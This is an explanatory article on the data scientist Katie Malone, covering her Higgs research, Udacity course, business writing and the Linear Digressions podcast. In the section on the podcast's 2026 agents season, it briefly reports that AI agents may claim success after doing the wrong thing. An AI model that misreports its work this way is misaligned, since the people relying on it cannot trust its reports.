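# Katie Malone: particle physicist, data scientist and host of Linear Digressions

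## How did Katie Malone get from particle physics to teaching machine learning?

Katie Malone is a data scientist, teacher and podcast host who trained as a particle physicist. She majored in engineering physics at Ohio State University and earned a doctorate in physics at Stanford, almost certainly in 2015, doing research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She taught the free Udacity course Intro to Machine Learning with Sebastian Thrun, who founded the online school. The course materials date back to about 2015. By March 2017 she was a data scientist at Civis Analytics, a data science software and consulting company, and by March 2018 she was a director of data science there, according to O'Reilly's *Katie Malone* (2018), a conference biography. She also worked at Tempus Labs, a health technology company. Linear Digressions, the podcast she made with Ben Jaffe,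 ended in July 2020 and returned in February 2026.

### Machine learning and classifiers

Machine learning means building programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Malone used a spam filter to explain how one works in *Katie Malone Intro to Machine Learning* (2017), an interview with Edaena Salinas for the software engineering podcast SE Radio. A user marks some emails as spam. The program makes a table of all the emails, with a row for each email and a column for each word, and enters a 1 if the email contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm then finds which words are most closely associated with the spam label, and the filter applies that pattern to unlabelled emails. Practitioners call this supervised learning because the examples come with the correct answers. Malone told Salinas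 that machine learning problems are rarely solved once and for all, and a spam filter has to be retrained as spammers change their wording.

Judging a classifier takes a metric, a number that measures how well a model does its job. Accuracy is the simplest: the number of cases the classifier got right, divided by the total. Precision and recall matter more when the thing sought is rare. Precision is the share of the cases a classifier flags that are truly positive, and recall is the share of the truly positive cases that it flags:

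precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 16 spam emails arrive and a filter flags 10 emails, 8 of them spam. The filter's precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

Malone warned Salinas that standard metrics usually don't measure what you care about. She said there are good options to start from, but "the artistry is knowing when to leave those options behind." Her work in physics helps show why.

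### The search for heavier Higgs bosons

O'Reilly's biography of Katie Malone mentions Higgs boson searches at CERN but doesn't name the experiment. *A Search for Non-Standard Model Higgs Bosons Produced in Association with b-Quarks*, a thesis Caitlin Malone submitted to Stanford's physics department in June 2015, fits that description. No record states outright that Caitlin and Katie are the same person. The match rests on the surname, the Stanford physics doctorate, the Higgs search at CERN, and the fact that Katie is a common short form of Caitlin.

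If the match is right, it settles which detector she worked on at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider. Some accounts put her on CMS. CERN catalogues the thesis under ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector, and lists the author's institute as SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford whose collider group belongs to ATLAS. (Claire Malone, a Cambridge physicist who also worked on ATLAS, is someone else.)

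The thesis came three years after physicists at the collider found a particle that looked like the Higgs boson of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles and forces. The discovery completed the theory's list of particles but didn't explain why the Higgs is so light. If the Standard Model holds up to extremely high energies, large corrections to the Higgs mass have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁰ to keep it that low. Supersymmetry, a family of theories that gives each known particle a partner, could avoid the need for such a precise cancellation, and it predicts at least four additional Higgs bosons. Malone looked for two of them, called A⁰ and H⁰.

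She searched for collisions that produced one of these particles along with extra b-quarks, and in which the new particle then decayed into a b-quark and an anti-b-quark. Detectors do not record quarks directly. Each quark turns into a spray of particles called a jet, so she looked for events with several jets from b-quarks. Ordinary collisions also produce many such events, so the physicist has to separate signal from background, which is a classification problem.

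Some invented numbers show what a classifier contributes. Take a sample with 100 signal events and 10,000 background events. Background counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the expected number, which is 100 here. An excess of 100 events could easily be chance. Physicists often gauge a search by dividing the signal by the square root of the background:

100 / √10,000 = 1

Now apply a classifier that keeps half the signal and 1% of the background. It leaves 50 signal events and 100 background events:

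50 / √100 = 5

Particle physicists start to speak of a discovery at a significance of roughly five. Precision has risen from about 1% to 33%, but recall has fallen to 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that called every event background would be right 99.0% of the time, while the useful classifier is right 98.5% of the time.

Malone's search involved this trade-off in identifying individual jets. A particle that contains a b-quark travels a short distance before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products often lead back to a point slightly away from the original collision. Tagging software uses such clues to give each jet a weight, and the physicist picks a threshold. With a higher threshold, a larger share of the jets that pass are real b-jets, but more real b-jets fail. Physicists use "efficiency" for the share of real b-jets that pass, which machine learning practitioners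 call recall.

The square-root formula also assumes that the physicist knows the expected background exactly, but nobody did, and much of the thesis concerns how to estimate it. Malone and a small team drew the estimate mainly from the collision data, with simulations as a check. They grouped events by the number of jets and by how strongly the tagging software identified a third b-jet. They then used a fit to compare the shape of the background across those groups, allowing for differences between them. To test the fit, they ran it on artificial datasets in which they knew the true signal, with 50 datasets for each combination of two masses and four signal strengths. They found no major bias, within a statistical error of about 15%.

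Malone credited her colleague Tim Barklow with the idea for another step, which combined three measurements, the momenta of two jets and their joint mass, into new axes. When the team was looking for heavier particles, this pushed the background towards lower values. The operation resembles principal component analysis, which compresses data to the directions in which it varies most and later appeared on the Udacity syllabus.

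The data showed no statistically significant excess over the background. Malone therefore set upper limits on how often collisions produce these particles and they then decay to b-quarks. The limits run from 1.79 to 0.25 picobarns, a unit for the likelihood of a collision outcome, across masses from 450 to 800 GeV, roughly four to six times the mass of the known Higgs boson. The search was the first of its type at ATLAS and reached higher masses than any previous search for A⁰ and H⁰ decaying to b-quarks. ATLAS physicists later ran a similar search at a higher collision energy. They again found no sign of a signal, and reported limits for masses up to 1,400 GeV in *Search for heavy neutral Higgs bosons produced in association with b-quarks* (2020).

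### Machine learning inside physics

In an undated interview with Udacity, Malone recalled that her undergraduate research group had done some machine learning. She said she became more serious about it in graduate school, when she took online courses while at CERN and sometimes played around with the methods on her physics projects.

People around her went further with machine learning. Jamie Saxon, a student on ATLAS, told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, about building a neural network to pick out photons for the Higgs discovery. A neural network is a model made of many simple, connected calculations, and the computer adjusts their settings until the outputs fit the examples. By the end of 2017, Michael Kagan, one of the postdoctoral researchers Malone thanked in her thesis, was leading ATLAS work on classification algorithms that identify particles, according to his introduction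 on Talk Python (2017).

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came to particle physics later than an outsider might expect. Malone discussed this with a friend from the field in the Linear Digressions episode *Interview with Alex Radovic, particle physicist turned machine learning researcher* (2019). In her episode notes, she points out that particle physicists were inventing tools for handling enormous datasets, including the world wide web, years before anyone used the job title "data scientist". Yet deep learning had "only really debuted in particle physics in the last few years". Saxon's photons are consistent with this, since not every neural network is deep. So Malone left physics at about the time deep learning was arriving there.

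### Leaving physics

Malone learned to program because physics required it. She told Udacity that for a while she knew only C++, the language of her undergraduate programme. In graduate school she spent an hour a week for one academic quarter working through an online course in Python, which she later used for most of her work. She called it "probably the single highest-return investment I've ever made".

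Malone knew she wanted to do something other than physics after her doctorate, and data science seemed the natural choice. It was still a big step, so she began with an internship, at an employer she did not name. She thought of it as an experiment, which made her more comfortable with it as a scientist. The internship also helped when she applied for permanent jobs, because it was evidence of a real interest in data science.

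In the same interview, Malone said that basic coding skills are nearly enough to start. Newcomers must also be willing to deal with mathematics and, perhaps more important, must enjoy working hands-on with real problems. She gave the example of her own hobby project to match wines with meals, where the hardest part by far was getting good data into a usable format.

She also discussed impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud among competent colleagues, in *A Good Heuristic for Pain Tolerance* (2018), an interview on the engineering podcast Embedded. The published notes list the topic but not what she said about it, so the Udacity interview is the fuller written account of her change of career. The notes also link to the courses she recommended to beginners, which were her own on Udacity and the machine learning course that the computer scientist Andrew Ng taught on Coursera.

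### The Udacity course

How Malone came to teach for Udacity is undocumented, although her interviewer there called her a former colleague. The course's launch date is also uncertain. In a blog review, *Intro to Machine Learning (UD 120)* (2025), a learner reported that some timestamps suggested the materials had existed since 2015, which would put the course close to the end of her doctorate.

It is also unclear who taught which lesson. Udacity's *Intro to Machine Learning* page lists Malone and Thrun as instructors but does not divide the lessons between them. O'Reilly's biography calls Malone "the instructor", while Class Central's catalogue entry, *Introduction to Machine Learning Course*, credits only Thrun. The blog reviewer also described the course as Thrun's. The catalogue credit is not good evidence that Malone's part was small, since Udacity names her first.

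The course opens with an introduction and goes straight to classifiers. Learners write them in Python with scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning tools. Naive Bayes comes first. It estimates from labelled examples how often each word appears in each category, then multiplies the probabilities as though the words occurred independently. Next is the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories. The decision tree follows, a chain of questions such as whether a number exceeds some threshold. To choose each question, the algorithm can use entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

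H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the group in category i. A group split evenly between two categories has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one category has an entropy of 0. The best question lowers the average entropy most, and the size of the drop is the information gain. In a small project, learners use a tree to work out who wrote each email in a set.

After a lesson on choosing an algorithm, the syllabus turns to data from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Lessons on regression, outliers, clustering and feature scaling follow. Regression predicts a number instead of a category. Malone's example for SE Radio was estimating someone's income from the price of their car. If the model predicts $100,000 and the actual income is $110,000, the error is $10,000, and averaging the squared errors over the whole dataset measures how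 well the line fits. Clustering looks for groups in unlabeled data. Malone told Salinas she found this hard in practice, because an analyst who finds no groups cannot easily tell whether the analysis was bad or the groups do not exist.

The remaining topics include feature selection, learning from text, principal component analysis, validation and evaluation metrics. Udacity counts 19 lessons in all.

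Learners disagreed about the course. Udacity's own page shows a rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 75 reviews, while Class Central's users gave it 3.9 from 20. Some Class Central reviewers liked the practical approach, the Python examples and the intuitive explanations. Critics called the mathematics sloppy or shallow and the quizzes opaque, and one found the course too slow for anyone with the background to follow the mathematics. These complaints are partly about the intended audience, since a course that teaches beginners to run a classifier in an afternoon will leave out derivations that a mathematically trained learner wants.

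The faults the blog reviewer reported are harder to excuse. Some materials still used the obsolete Python 2, some grading scripts returned errors unrelated to the learner's code, and one project depended on a later lesson. The reviewer still preferred the course to a book and a search engine. Udacity says it last updated the course on 23 April 2025, a few weeks after that review, so some of the faults may be gone. The course is still free and was still getting new reviews in April 2026.

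### Finding suspects at Enron

For the final project, learners train a classifier to identify "persons of interest" in the Enron fraud from employees' finances and email records. Descriptions of the project often put the dataset at 146 records, 18 of them persons of interest, though Udacity's course page gives no count. If those figures are right, a program that flags nobody is about 88% accurate (correct on 128 of 146 records) but has zero recall, which is the same lesson as in the Higgs example.

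The blog reviewer, for example, guessed that the conspirators wrote to each other regularly, and built a feature, an input for the model, from the share of each employee's messages that went to or came from persons of interest. By trial and error, the reviewer settled on counting messages received five times as much as messages sent. But counting emails to persons of interest requires knowing who they are, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The exercise works because the dataset includes the counts, but an investigator starting from nothing would not have them.

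Several versions of the reviewer's decision tree got every case right on a single test set, but this is weak evidence because the set was small. The scores imply that it had 26 people, two of them persons of interest, so one lucky guess could move recall by 50 percentage points. The project's grading script is tougher because it repeats the test over many random splits of the data. The reviewer's run produced 9,000 predictions, 1,000 of them about persons of interest. The reviewer also tried k-nearest neighbours, which gives each case the most common label among the cases most similar to it. The first row below is the score for flagging nobody on the same predictions.

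| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 88.9% | undefined | 0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 78.2% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Decision tree | 89.4% | 52.0% | 55.0% |

The decision tree is barely more accurate than flagging no one, but it made 550 correct identifications, with 507 false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the people it flags. The reviewer did not mind the false alarms, assuming a human investigator would check the list and clear the innocent.

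## What did she do as a data scientist, and what did she write about the work?

Malone worked at Civis Analytics, a company that grew out of the data team on Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. Unlike the classifier in the Enron project, which is scored but never used, the models she worked on there were ones that clients meant to act on.

By 2018, according to O'Reilly, she was a director of data science and led a team that advised Civis's consultants on technical questions and methods. The team also wrote the core machine learning software underlying the company's Data Science Platform.

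### Earning trust at Civis

Malone spoke about building such teams on 6 March 2018 at Strata, a data industry conference in San Jose. In the abstract for *From the presidential campaign trail to the enterprise* (2018), she compared a political campaign to a company that sells to consumers. Both work under pressure and to tight deadlines, with shifting priorities. Noisy data arrives quickly and has to go into existing models. The analysts care about what individuals will do, and the best method often isn't obvious.

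Her main case was a national healthcare non-profit. After the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance in the United States, the non-profit needed to tell people across the country about coverage and persuade them to sign up. Civis worked on everything from collecting the data and building models to testing messages and contacting the public. Afterwards, Civis found that its technical solutions and ways of working didn't scale.

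Malone's answer began with trust in the process, which the data team, the decision makers and the IT staff all need. The IT staff are easy to forget, but they control access to the data, and no model can be built without it. She also distinguished problems that technology can solve from those that need social and cultural changes.

Malone was speaking for a company that sold this kind of help, and her abstract gives no measurements. But there is some independent support from Kross and Guo (2021), two researchers at UC San Diego who interviewed ten data scientists in industry and academia about their work with clients. They found a workflow of six stages. In the first four, the data scientist builds trust, learns the client's constraints, frames the problem with the client, and connects data science to what the client knows about the field. The technical analysis comes fifth, and the last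 stage is counselling, to help clients cope emotionally. Ten interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that Malone's concern with trust was more than a sales pitch.

The day after her talk, Malone and her colleague Skipper Seabold gave another on choosing projects. A data science team often has more good ideas than it has time to pursue, and the two presented the framework their own team used to pick among them.

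### Tempus Labs and later jobs

Malone had moved to Tempus Labs by 2020. *Prof. Rich Wolski publishes in Harvard Data Science Review*, UC Santa Barbara's notice of an article she wrote with Wolski, gives that affiliation. The company works in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, and Tempus (2022) described itself as a leader in that field and in artificial intelligence. Malone's job title and projects there are undocumented.

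It is also unclear which companies, if any, employed Malone after Civis and Tempus. She was a guest on the Harvard Data Science Review podcast on 31 August 2026, and her biography for the episode mentions data science work "in startups, high-growth tech and enterprises" but names no companies. Some of that work could have been at Civis and Tempus, so the biography doesn't show how many jobs she had after them.

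### What a metric is worth to a manager

Malone's articles for the open-access Harvard Data Science Review are the best record of what she learned from this work. In one, she argued that the metrics data scientists learn to optimise are "fundamentally useless to and disconnected from business stakeholders without heavy translation". Stakeholders are people with an interest in the result, such as the manager who decides whether to use the model.

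In an invented example of the translation, a firm uses a classifier to find customers who are about to leave and sends a $10 offer to each of the 1,000 it flags. Half of those who really were about to leave stay because of the offer, and each of them is worth $150 to the firm. How much the firm gains or loses depends on the classifier's precision, the share of flagged customers who really were about to leave.

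| | 20% precision | 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged customers about to leave | 200 | 100 |
| Customers who stay because of the offer | 100 | 50 |
| Value of those customers | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Cost of 1,000 offers | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$5,000 | −$2,500 |

A manager who hears only that precision is 20% has no way to tell that the campaign will make money. Many would guess that a model wrong about four customers in five is worthless. To find the break-even point, let p be the precision. Each offer brings in p × 0.5 × $150 on average and costs $10:

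p × 0.5 × $150 = $10, so p ≈ 13.3%

The data scientist can't calculate that threshold from the test data alone. Marketing or finance has to supply the value of a customer, and someone has to estimate how many people the offer will persuade to stay. If it persuades only a quarter of them, the break-even precision doubles to about 27%, and the better of the two classifiers loses money too.

Eric Siegel, who wrote a book on machine learning deployment, quoted Malone's sentence approvingly in *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. His example is a bank that handles 100 million card transactions a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. Each fraud the bank misses costs it $500, and each legitimate purchase it blocks costs it $100. The model in the example saves the bank $16 million a year, even though it is 99.8% accurate and approving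 every transaction would be 99.9% accurate.

If those figures are exact, the model catches 65,000 frauds, misses 35,000 and blocks 165,000 legitimate purchases. Its precision is only about 28%. The bank still gains overall because catching a fraud saves five times what a false alarm costs.

A reader commented that the cost of inconveniencing a customer is hard to estimate in practice. This is a serious objection, because if a blocked purchase costs the bank $200 instead of $100, the same model loses $500,000 a year, although the bank could respond by blocking fewer transactions. Replying to another comment, Siegel wrote that a reasonable estimate is still much better than the usual practice of making none. That seems right, as long as the data scientist shows the manager how much the result changes when the estimates change.

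Data scientists mostly know about the problem. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, which Siegel cites, they ranked business measures such as revenue and return on investment as most important, but said they most commonly measured technical ones. Siegel puts much of the blame on software tools that report little besides technical measures. Language also contributes to the problem. *Effective Communication* (2023), part of a series on failed data science projects from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and analytics, says that business people and data scientists "rarely speak the same language".

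### Software that volunteers maintain

Managers are even less likely to see data scientists' dependence on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. In *Doing Data Science on the Shoulders of Giants* (2020), Malone and Rich Wolski, a computer scientist at UC Santa Barbara, argued that nearly every data scientist relies on such software. One example is the scikit-learn library that her Udacity students used.

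A small number of people do a disproportionate share of the maintenance. Some have institutional support, but many are volunteers. A company can therefore build a product on a library without paying anyone to maintain it, and may notice the risk only when the maintainer stops. Malone and Wolski concluded that the health of the field depends on both individuals and institutions supporting these projects. The article appeared in April 2020, and Malone and Ben Jaffe discussed the subject on their podcast that June, according to the episode notes on Podfriend's *Linear Digressions*.

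### Planning for deployment

In 2021 Malone and Thomas Davenport, a research fellow at MIT, wrote in the same journal about deployment, which means putting a model into everyday use in an organisation. They treated it as a change in how people do their jobs, and argued that many projects fail because the team builds the algorithm first and only then asks where it will fit.

Their largest example was Orion, the system that plans routes for UPS drivers. UPS spent ten years and several hundred million dollars on it, mostly on deployment and managing the change. The company had to get a complex algorithm running on servers and handheld devices, convince drivers and their supervisors that it worked, and change how staff sorted and loaded packages.

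Malone and Davenport wanted the data scientist to start by watching the people who do the task now, to learn how they make decisions, where their data comes from and what each kind of mistake would cost. In the example of the $10 offer, someone would ask at this stage what a lost customer is worth. The data scientist also has to win over the manager responsible for the process, who may never follow the technical details and so has to trust that the data scientist understands the problem and won't create new ones.

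The existing technology also matters, because a model that does well in development can fail if the live data arrives late, changes unpredictably or differs from the data the team used to build it. Some choices that improve a model on paper make it harder to use. A complex model may fit the data better than one people can explain, but the gain may not be worth it if managers hesitate to adopt it. A new input doesn't help if front-line staff can't provide it.

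After a model launches, someone has to check whether people are using it properly, whether it is paying for itself and whether its predictions show bias. Malone and Davenport observed that by then the data scientist has usually moved on to the next model and left someone else with a system that is hard to debug.

Malone and Davenport didn't expect one person to do all this. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, pairs a data scientist with an adviser who handles relations with the department that will use the model. They recommended giving someone on the team primary responsibility for the whole implementation. They also suggested that new data scientists start by maintaining a model already in use, because few of them have learned these skills at university. They wrote that doctoral programmes that lead to data science, such as those in physics, where Malone did her own doctorate,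 are unlikely to cover business deployment.

Weeks of interviews are wasted if the data turns out to contain no useful pattern, so it may make sense to build a quick trial model before doing most of this planning. Much of the advice suits large companies best, since a small one may not have a separate adviser or engineer to share the work.

Malone may also have edited Active Industrial Learning, the journal's column on data science in industry. Davenport used to co-edit it, according to his successor, Miguel Paredes, in the podcast interview *Active Industrial Learning* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2026). The column editors' note at the top of the deployment article introduces the article in the first person, as though the editors had written it themselves. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Malone was Davenport's co-editor in 2021.

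### How often models reach everyday use

Malone and Davenport supported their case with surveys from the years before ChatGPT. In a 2017 Rexer Analytics survey, only 13% of data scientists said their models always reached deployment. Karl Rexer, who ran the surveys, said the results had barely changed since 2009. NewVantage Partners, another consultancy, found in 2019 that 91.5% of the large financial and life sciences firms it surveyed were investing in AI, but only 14.6% had put it into widespread production. In a global McKinsey survey the same year, 30% of respondents were using AI across several parts of their business.

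The 13% figure is the share of respondents who answered "always", so the share of models that reach deployment could be higher. A data scientist who gets 19 models out of 20 into use could not truthfully give that answer. An undeployed model isn't necessarily a failure either, since a team is right to drop a bad model.

Most of the numbers also came from consultancies, which sell help with the problem they are measuring. Malone and Davenport took the 13% from a press release in which the software company Alteryx announced a product for deploying models. Davenport disclosed that he was an adviser to NewVantage. The figures are weak evidence for the size of the problem, though these commercial interests don't make them false.

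A year later, TDWI, an organisation that trains data professionals, acknowledged in *Coming Soon to Analytics Teams* (2022) that few studies measure the exact failure rate. It instead cited the research firm Gartner's projection that only 20% of analytics projects would deliver business value through 2022. Because that figure was a projection, it can't confirm the surveys.

Practitioners still describe the same difficulty. Siegel wrote after the 2023 Rexer survey that most new machine learning projects fail to deploy. In July 2026 Paredes told Harvard Data Science Review that publications for business leaders often leave out the practical details that make projects break. He meant AI projects in general, including those built on newer tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.

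### When an accurate model doesn't help patients

Deployment alone doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In an episode of 19 July 2020, Malone and Jaffe discussed two medical algorithms that interpret images, one to diagnose diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and the other to classify liver cancer. They asked whether patients were getting better care as a result. According to the notes on Podfriend, their answer "isn't no, exactly, but it's not a resounding yes".

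One difficulty was image quality. An algorithm may give a faster diagnosis but only work with images that meet strict requirements, while a human could have used a poorer one. The time saved in reading the image can then be spent on taking one that is good enough.

This can undo a high score. Suppose, for example, that 100 patients at a clinic have retinopathy. A human grader looks at every image and finds 85 of the cases. An algorithm finds 95% of the cases in the images it accepts, so it would beat the grader by ten percentage points in a test that used only good images. But at the clinic it rejects one image in five. If it rejects images of sick and healthy patients equally often, it accepts images from 80 of the 100 patients and finds 76 cases. The other 20 patients need a new photograph or an appointment with a specialist, and some may not come back.

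The hosts also worried about the kind of mistakes a model makes. An algorithm that is right most of the time may still be a poor choice if its failures are more dramatic than those it replaces. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a tumour can order another test, while a program that confidently labels it harmless may end the investigation. Counting errors would miss that difference, as accuracy did in Siegel's bank, and in a clinic it is much harder to agree on how bad each error is.

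## How did Linear Digressions begin, end and return?

The episode on medical algorithms was the last regular one before Malone and Jaffe stopped the podcast in July 2020. They had been explaining machine learning to listeners for more than five and a half years.

### Ben Jaffe and the first episodes

Ben Jaffe is a web developer, teacher and musician. According to his undated author biography at InformIT, a seller of technical books, he taught HTML, CSS and JavaScript for training companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and had his own web development firm. He also co-hosted GeekSpeak, a weekly radio show and podcast about science and technology. How he and Malone met is unclear.

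The oldest episode in the show's feed, the ten-minute "Hunting for the Higgs", came out on 16 November 2014. It covers a contest ATLAS ran that summer, in which outsiders tried machine learning methods on data about the Higgs boson. If the Stanford thesis is Malone's, she was working on ATLAS then and submitted the thesis about seven months later. The hosts marked the show's fourth birthday in October 2018, so they may have begun work a few weeks before they published anything.

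It is also unclear how they divided the talking. Malone had the research background, and when the episode notes identify who "I" is, it is usually her. This suggests that she wrote at least some of the notes, but it doesn't show that she did most of the talking.

### The usual episode

Most episodes explain one paper, method or odd application. The early ones ran for about 9 to 13 minutes. The median across the whole run is 19 minutes, according to the directory Play Podcasts, and most episodes last between 15 and 24 minutes.

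An episode from November 2014 covered a program that writes jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y: Z". The program searches a large body of text for an adjective that often appears with each of two nouns that rarely appear together. In January 2015 Malone described her attempt to build a detector for the "um"s that she and Jaffe kept cutting out of their recordings. They had noticed they could almost spot an "um" by eye in the sound wave. She returned to the project in 2016 to explain dynamic time warping, a way to line up two recordings when one is slightly stretched.

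The hosts sometimes made mistakes. In the notes for an episode on baseball's World Series, which ends when one team has won four games, they wrongly wrote that series of four, five, six and seven games are equally likely if each game is independent. Even when the teams are evenly matched, the probability of a four-game series is only 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, because one team must win every game. The probability is 25% for five games and 31.25% each for six and seven. The hosts attributed the high number of four-game and seven-game series to psychology. But even without psychological effects, seven-game series should be more common than five-game ones, and unevenly matched teams would produce extra four-game series.

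Other episodes drew on Malone's own work. One from May 2016 was about how she designed and built the Enron project, the main project in the Udacity course, which included merging datasets that nobody had combined before. That October she discussed a project she had just finished on how data could help fight cancer, which she did for the US Vice President's Cancer Moonshot initiative. In 2019 she and Michelangelo D'Agostino, a data science executive at the retail company Shoprunner, spent three episodes on *The Care and Feeding of Data Scientists*, a report they had written for O'Reilly about managing data science teams.

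Guests also came on to discuss their research. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng talked about founding the Harvard Data Science Review, where Malone later published her articles.

### An example: Stein's paradox

On 26 February 2017 the show covered Stein's paradox, and the hosts ran the episode again in May 2020. The example in the notes on Podfriend is a baseball player's batting average, which is his hits divided by his official attempts, or at-bats. Early in a season, the obvious way to estimate a player's ability is to take his average so far. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that when there are at least three quantities to estimate, another method has a smaller total squared error on average, under standard assumptions and whatever the true values are. The James-Stein estimator achieves this by pulling every estimate towards a common value.

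Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave the best-known demonstration in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They took the averages of 18 major-league players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season and used them to predict how each would hit for the rest of it. The group's average was .265. The formula for each player is:

estimate = group average + c × (player's average − group average)

c = 1 − (k − 3)σ² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

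Here k is the number of players, yᵢ is each player's average and ȳ is the group's average. σ² is the variance that luck alone produces over 45 at-bats, roughly .265 × .735 / 45, or 0.00433. The squared distances of the 18 players from the group's average add up to about 0.0825. So c is about 1 − (15 × 0.00433 / 0.0825), or 0.21, and each player keeps only about a fifth of his distance from the group's average.

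| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

The new estimates were closer than the plain averages for 16 of the 18 players, and the total squared error fell from .077 to .022.

The pull helps because 45 at-bats is a small sample. If all 18 players had exactly the same ability, luck alone would give their averages a standard deviation of about .066. The actual figure was about .070, so most of the difference between the players was probably luck. A player at the top of the list after 45 at-bats is probably good, but he has probably also been lucky, and the luck won't last.

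The method can still make the estimate for a particular player worse. Rodriguez hit almost exactly as his early average predicted, so the pull made his estimate less accurate. Clemente was an exceptional hitter, and the method rated him far too low, though its estimate of .294 was still slightly closer than his early average of .400. Stein's guarantee covers only the total error across the group, not the error for any one player.

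The proof also holds for unrelated quantities, such as a batting average and the price of tea, which seems strange. But if the true values are far apart compared with the random error, the sum at the bottom of the fraction is large and c is close to 1, so the formula barely changes the estimates and the gain is tiny.

### The farewell

On 26 July 2020, Malone and Jaffe released what they planned as their last episode. It has no data science in it, and the hosts spend its 35 minutes reminiscing and thanking their audience. They wrote in the episode notes that the podcast had grown from a side project into a huge part of their lives.

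The notes don't include their reasons for stopping. Jaffe gave one a few weeks later as a guest on GeekSpeak: "At some point you say, we've accomplished our objective" (quoted in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *GeekSpeak's Lyle Troxell Celebrates 20 Years of Hosting*, 2020). Malone's reasons are unclear.

### The return

Linear Digressions returned with two new episodes on 14 February 2026, a little over five and a half years after the farewell. One was about whether generative AI weakens critical thinking, and the other about training chatbots on human preferences. A two-minute announcement, "We're Back", followed on 16 February, with a joke in the notes that nothing much had happened in AI in the meantime.

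Whether Jaffe came back as a regular host is less clear. Apple Podcasts used to credit both him and Malone as the show's creators, but in 2026 it credited only Malone. The notes for several of the first new episodes are in the first person singular, which suggests a single presenter. Podfriend still lists both as hosts, but that credit may well be out of date. The best evidence that he returned is the notes for 13 April 2026, which describe "Katie and Ben" discussing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. He probably took part in that episode, but that isn't enough to show that he became a regular host again.

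The subjects changed more clearly. In 2016 the hosts covered opinion polls, climate models and the algorithms that control motorway on-ramps. By 2019 they spent much of their time on experiments, databases and the organisation of data science teams. Most of the 2026 episodes are about language models, which are trained on text to predict and produce more text. The older show had covered these too, for example in a January 2019 episode on pre-training, but as one subject among many. In July 2018 the hosts asked whether an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, was coming, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Linear Digressions*.

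The format stayed much the same. The episode of 23 February 2026, for example, explains verbalized sampling, a technique from one paper. A language model asked ten times for a joke may give ten similar jokes. One cause is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes the model towards the most typical answer. With verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each, which draws out less typical answers.

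The hosts also returned to some old concerns. In early 2020 they had warned about popular metrics in *Data scientists: beware of simple metrics*. On 30 March 2026 they discussed benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. Their two examples were MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

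They also discussed data contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a 1,000-question test without memorised answers, but has memorised the answers to 200 of the questions. It gets those 200 right, plus 60% of the other 800, and scores 68%. Some test files therefore contain a canary string, a unique run of characters that helps developers find the files and remove them before training. Malone and Jaffe had made an episode about a similar problem in May 2016, when it mainly affected data science competitions.

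### A season on AI agents

On 20 April 2026 the show began a season about AI agents, which are language models that take actions in several steps, using tools such as web search or code. The first episode covered what counts as an agent, and ten more were promised.

The next four episodes explained the parts of an agent. Episode 2 covered tools, starting with a method called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. It identifies what information it needs, runs a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Episode 3 was about how models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. That led to memory in episode 4, because everything an agent needs for a task has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Episode 5 was about planning.

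Episode 6 covered the ways agents fail, including chains of errors. If one mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better. Failures can also be hard to see, since an agent may report success after doing the wrong thing. Episode 7 was about how to measure performance when that happens.

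Episode 8, on 8 June, was about when several agents work better than one. The next two covered trust and oversight, then cost. The cost episode started with the highways that the planner Robert Moses built in mid-century New York, which could leave commutes slower. Similarly, total spending on language models has kept rising while the price of each token, the small piece of text that providers charge for, has dropped sharply. If the price falls by 90% and people use 20 times as many tokens, they spend twice as much.

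The show had reached episode 10 by late June 2026. Episodes came out weekly, so the eleventh would have been due around the end of that month, but it is uncertain whether it came out on time or what followed between July and December.

### Episodes and audience

Directories give slightly different episode counts, mostly because the counts were taken on different dates. Apple listed 291 episodes for 2014 to 2020. Six more had appeared by 9 March 2026, when Podstatus, a podcast-tracking service, listed 297. Play Podcasts listed 310 on 8 June, including 19 from 2026, which also leaves 291 for the original run. Podfriend's count of 308 at the start of June seems to be one short. Episodes 9 and 10 of the agents season bring the total to 312.

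There are fewer separate topics than episodes because the hosts often repeated old episodes when they were on holiday. The busiest year was 2016, with 62 episodes, and the whole catalogue is roughly 100 hours long.

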